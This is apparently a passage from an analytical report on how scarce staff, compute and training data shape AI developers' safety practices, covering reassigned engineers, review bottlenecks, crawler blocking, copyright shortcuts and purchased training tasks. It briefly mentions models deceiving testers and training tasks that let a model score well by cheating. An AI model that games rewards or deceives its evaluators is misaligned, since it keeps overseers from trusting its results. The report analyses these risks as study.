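Safety researchers often know how the newest models work, which is information that rivals want. Anthropic excludes model designs from what its staff should share with METR. OpenAI fired the three researchers after investigating a leak about Astra's design, and Korbak says some former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. Competition to build better models may therefore make it harder to share safety methods.

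### Moving product engineers to security

Developers can also reassign existing staff. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet fixed conditions before returning to its usual work. Most had done so by early summer.

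Anthropic took this safety measure while short of compute, as OpenAI did with its extra monitoring. Anthropic also had commercial reasons, since better reliability pleases customers and better security protects its models from theft. The effort largely did not cover external testing environments, where the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July took place.

Moving product engineers onto safety teams seems to help most where ordinary engineering skill is enough. These engineers can restrict access to a model's files, for example, but may not be able to tell whether the model is deceiving its testers. By July, Anthropic was looking for 32 safety and security specialists, according to OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026).

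### Can AI do the researchers' work?

AI systems now do much of the programming that AI research requires. In September 2026, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint. In the third quarter, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, though research output has not necessarily grown by the same factor.

Someone also has to check the code. If Anthropic's engineers could each review only as much as they wrote in 2024, they would now review about 2 percent of the code. Anthropic's automated review of changes to its infrastructure code helps, but people still have to decide whether that review is reliable.

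Suppose a research project takes one person eight days to carry out and a colleague two days to check. If an AI system carries it out, only the two days of checking remain, so the same staff can complete five times as many projects. If the AI's work takes four days to check because its mistakes are harder to find, they can complete only two and a half times as many. In both cases, the number of people who can judge the work limits how much of it the developer can safely use. Designs that hide more of a model's reasoning would worsen the shortage of such people.

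Automation hasn't yet made researchers cheap to hire, judging by Anthropic's share-based pay. AI may be replacing routine programming while making the best researchers more valuable, because each can now direct far more work. Automation also turns part of the staff shortage into a compute shortage, since AI systems that do research need chips.

The same systems could help safety teams by running tests or looking for faults in training environments. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI. If this plan succeeds, developers may depend less on the researchers who signed "Pacing the Frontier", and a threat to resign would have less effect. The people who check the AI's work would keep their influence only if developers chose to wait for their approval before releasing a model.

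## Shortage of training data and the shortcuts taken to get it

Training doesn't use up data, but data becomes scarce when whoever controls it denies developers access. A website may block the crawlers that developers use to collect its pages. A publisher may sell its archive to a single developer, and only OpenAI has people's conversations with ChatGPT. 刘 and 段 (2026) argue in *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌* that the most valuable data is the hardest to get because its owners fear helping their competitors.

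Developers have less reason to hoard data than chips, because buying a data licence doesn't reduce the supply for rivals unless the licence is exclusive. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that some news sites blocked every popular AI crawler except one, because they had a licensing agreement with its operator. But an owner can often earn more by selling the same data to more than one developer. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, and Reddit has also sold access to OpenAI.

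### How much text is left

The best-known forecast is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). It estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 100 and 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80 percent chance that developers will be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

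In 2022, they had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date later because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than collections of books and papers, and because a model can learn from the same text several times. These two findings multiplied the estimated stock by 10 to 25, so another discovery could easily move the date again.

The date when the text runs out also depends on the size of the models. For a fixed amount of training compute, a developer gets the best performance from about 20 tokens of text per parameter. But a smaller model trained on more text needs less compute to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if developers used five times this ratio, the text would run out by 2027, and at 100 times the ratio by 2025. A chip shortage makes smaller models more attractive, so developers may use up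 the text sooner.

In *A Stargate for Data*, published in July 2026, the AI researcher Will Depue wrote that developers were "entering a data-limited regime". He thought they were running short even of hard practice tasks for reinforcement learning. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this kind of claim because almost all AI models learned from the public web. Both may be right, since Depue also says that most useful data is private. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, so Chinese developers have less public text in their own language. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

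Spending roughly indicates which input is scarcer. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers spent far more on compute than on data, and they expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Depue estimates that the whole industry spends roughly $7 billion a year with data suppliers, less than Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. His figure excludes developers' spending on collecting their own data, but the gap is so large that compute was probably still the scarcer input.

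Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress immediately either. Developers could train larger models on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate could be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off.

### Websites close to crawlers

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers they allow, but crawlers can ignore it. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three large public training datasets. In the year to April 2024, the share of text from sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. Among the largest and most important sites, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. It rose fastest among news sites, from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent.

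No single developer lost access to this much text, because the total includes any site that blocked at least one crawler. In the main sources of C4, one of the three datasets, sites blocked OpenAI from 25.9 percent of the text, Anthropic from 13.3 percent and Meta from 4.1 percent. The text in C4 dates from 2019, and developers who had already downloaded it still had their copies, so the blocks mostly keep them from collecting new pages.

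Later counts appear in Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025); *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025); *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, a news industry standards body; and Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026). These counts measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
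|---|---|---|
| Calvano, July 2025 | The 1,000 most popular websites with any rule for OpenAI's main crawler | Almost 21% |
| *Strategic Response* | The 30 largest news publishers that had ever blocked an OpenAI crawler | About 75% |
| *Strategic Response* | The 500 largest news sites that blocked AI crawlers | Under 60% |
| *Strategic Response* | Leading retailers that blocked AI crawlers | Under 10% |
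| IPTC, 2026 | Sites it tracks that block OpenAI's main crawler | About 38% |
| Rijo, September 2026 | Sites using Cloudflare that block AI training | 17% |

Data from Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up more than a fifth of websites, help explain why websites block AI crawlers. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler read about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a website, OpenAI's crawler 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). But *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* estimates that large news publishers lost about 7 percent of their visits within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers, although the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

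Google has an advantage here because its main crawler gathers pages for both search and AI. Under 1 percent of Cloudflare's sites refuse search crawlers, since most need the visitors. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report from July 2026, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear estimate that Google can reach about twice as much information as the leading AI companies. Cloudflare planned to start blocking such mixed crawlers by default on 15 September on pages with advertisements (Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*), but Rijo reports that it dropped the block on Google's crawler. Cloudflare sells tools for charging AI companies, so it has an interest in the dispute.

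### Did developers scrape faster as access closed?

OpenAI's main crawler made 147 percent more requests in July 2025 than a year earlier, and Meta's made 843 percent more, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web*. Over roughly the same period, the share of Cloudflare's sites that OpenAI's crawler reached fell from 35.5 to 29 percent. More requests to fewer sites would be consistent with OpenAI rushing to copy what remained open.

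But some of this growth was one company overtaking another. Cloudflare also reports that between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI's share of AI crawling rose from 5 to 30 percent, while that of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fell from 42 to 7 percent. If OpenAI's share grew sixfold while its requests grew only about two and a half times, total AI crawling may have shrunk. This is a rough calculation because the two sets of figures cover slightly different months.

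Crawling for AI training appears to have grown faster recently. Weiss and colleagues report that it accounted for 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22 percent in spring 2025. If other crawling had stayed the same, training requests would have grown almost fourfold. Developers might have crawled more even without a shortage of data, since demand for AI was booming.

A surge in crawling just before a known deadline, like the Chinese orders for chips before export controls, would be better evidence of a rush. Cloudflare announced its September 2026 defaults about two and a half months ahead, but nobody seems to have reported a surge on the affected pages over the summer.

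### Videos, books and private chats

By late 2021, OpenAI had used up the reputable English text it could find online, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. It built a speech-recognition tool called Whisper, transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and trained GPT-4 on the transcripts. Some employees discussed whether this broke YouTube's rules. The documented motive is scarcity. OpenAI ran short about a year before it launched ChatGPT and well before websites began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers, so neither the boom that followed ChatGPT nor those blocks can have caused the shortage.

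Google, which owns YouTube, also transcribed videos and says its agreements with creators allowed this. According to Fortune (2024), the newspaper also reported that Google chose not to denounce OpenAI because it feared drawing attention to its own use of videos. If so, each company's use of the videos made it less risky for the other to use them.

Google broadened its terms of service in 2023. Members of its privacy team said one aim was to use public Google Docs and restaurant reviews in more of its AI products. This shows that Google wanted more data, but not that it had run short. Google told The New York Times that it did not use data from its office software outside an experimental programme.

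In 2023, managers, lawyers and engineers at Meta discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster. They also considered gathering copyrighted work from across the internet and accepting the lawsuits, because negotiating licences would take too long. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that such conduct was predictable in an arms race for data. Meta's case fits his explanation best of all these cases, because the discussions came after ChatGPT's launch and speed was the stated reason.

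Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In June 2025, the American judge William Alsup ruled that training on books could be fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic could have bought many of the books, but the judge found that it had wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog". This suggests that it was trying to save effort and time, not responding to a scarcity of books. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. At an assumed $20 a copy, buying the same books would have cost about $10 million. By the time of the ruling, Anthropic had switched to buying printed books and scanning them.

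In August 2025, Anthropic asked consumers who use Claude whether it could train on their chats, with the switch set to yes by default. For those who agreed, it extended data retention from 30 days to five years. The company said the chats would improve its models and help it detect misuse, and it didn't mention a shortage. OpenAI was already training on ChatGPT conversations unless users opted out, so Anthropic may have been matching a rival. Chats also give a developer data that competitors can't collect, unlike web pages.

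### What the shortcuts mean for safety

Copying a novel without permission harms its author, but it doesn't make a model more likely to help with a cyberattack. Training on private chats is closer to a safety problem, because a model might repeat one user's personal details to another. Anthropic said it would filter or obscure sensitive information. Legal risk may also make developers more secretive about their training data, which would keep outsiders from checking it for dangerous material.

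Haste could do more direct harm if it led developers to filter their data less. None of the reports on these shortcuts describes a developer loosening its filters, and a shortage of text is only a weak reason to do so. If a filter for dangerous material removes 2 percent of a developer's text, the developer may be unable to replace those pages. But it can repeat the other 98 percent slightly more often with little loss, because models can learn from the same text several times.

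A shortage of training data gives developers a good reason to filter for quality, since careful filtering made web pages so useful for training. But a quality filter doesn't screen for harmful content, so it will keep a well-written article on how to make a virus more dangerous.

The blocks may lower the quality of the text that crawlers can still collect. Longpre and colleagues expect crawlers that respect the blocks to collect less news and more text from shops and organisations. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) finds that misinformation sites restrict AI crawlers less often than reputable news sites do. A developer that obeys robots.txt could therefore end up with worse text than one that ignores it, unless it pays for licences. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 deals between publishers and AI companies since 2023. 刘 and 段 value News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI at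 over $250 million, a sum OpenAI can afford far more easily than a start-up can.

### Synthetic data and purchased tasks

Developers can also train a model on *synthetic data*, which is data generated by another model. 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* describes research in *Nature* in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text produced nonsense within a few generations. Researchers call this *model collapse*, and it starts with the loss of rare cases. Suppose one in 100 documents mentions an unusual side effect of a drug. If a model writes 100 new documents, each with a one in 100 chance of mentioning the side effect, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them does. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents would never learn of it. Developers can avoid this by keeping the original documents in the training data.

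Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers. A program can run code or verify a proof, and the developer can discard whatever fails. 刘 and 段 warn that in fields without such checks, synthetic data often just amplifies noise. This is a problem for safety training, because no program can reliably check whether a model's advice to a distressed person was wise.

Developers increasingly buy data made to order instead. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, says Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training data, increased its revenue 18-fold in a year. Snorkel has experts set rules, which software then applies to many examples. For one cancer hospital, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patients' records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model was right 93 percent of the time.

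Depue says that a large fraction of the hard tasks for reinforcement learning already comes from paid human experts. He adds that quality control "can vary massively". Faults in these tasks are easy to miss. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 tasks, of which 2 percent let a model score well by cheating. If its staff inspect 100 at random, they have a 13 percent chance of finding no faulty tasks. Even if they find two, 198 remain.

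Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments comes closest to showing that a shortage of data leads developers to take shortcuts, though the company doesn't attribute the backlog to a shortage of text. As Depue argues, dwindling text may add to the demand for these environments. But Anthropic would probably have wanted many of them anyway, because reading web pages is a poor way for a model to learn to do long tasks on its own.
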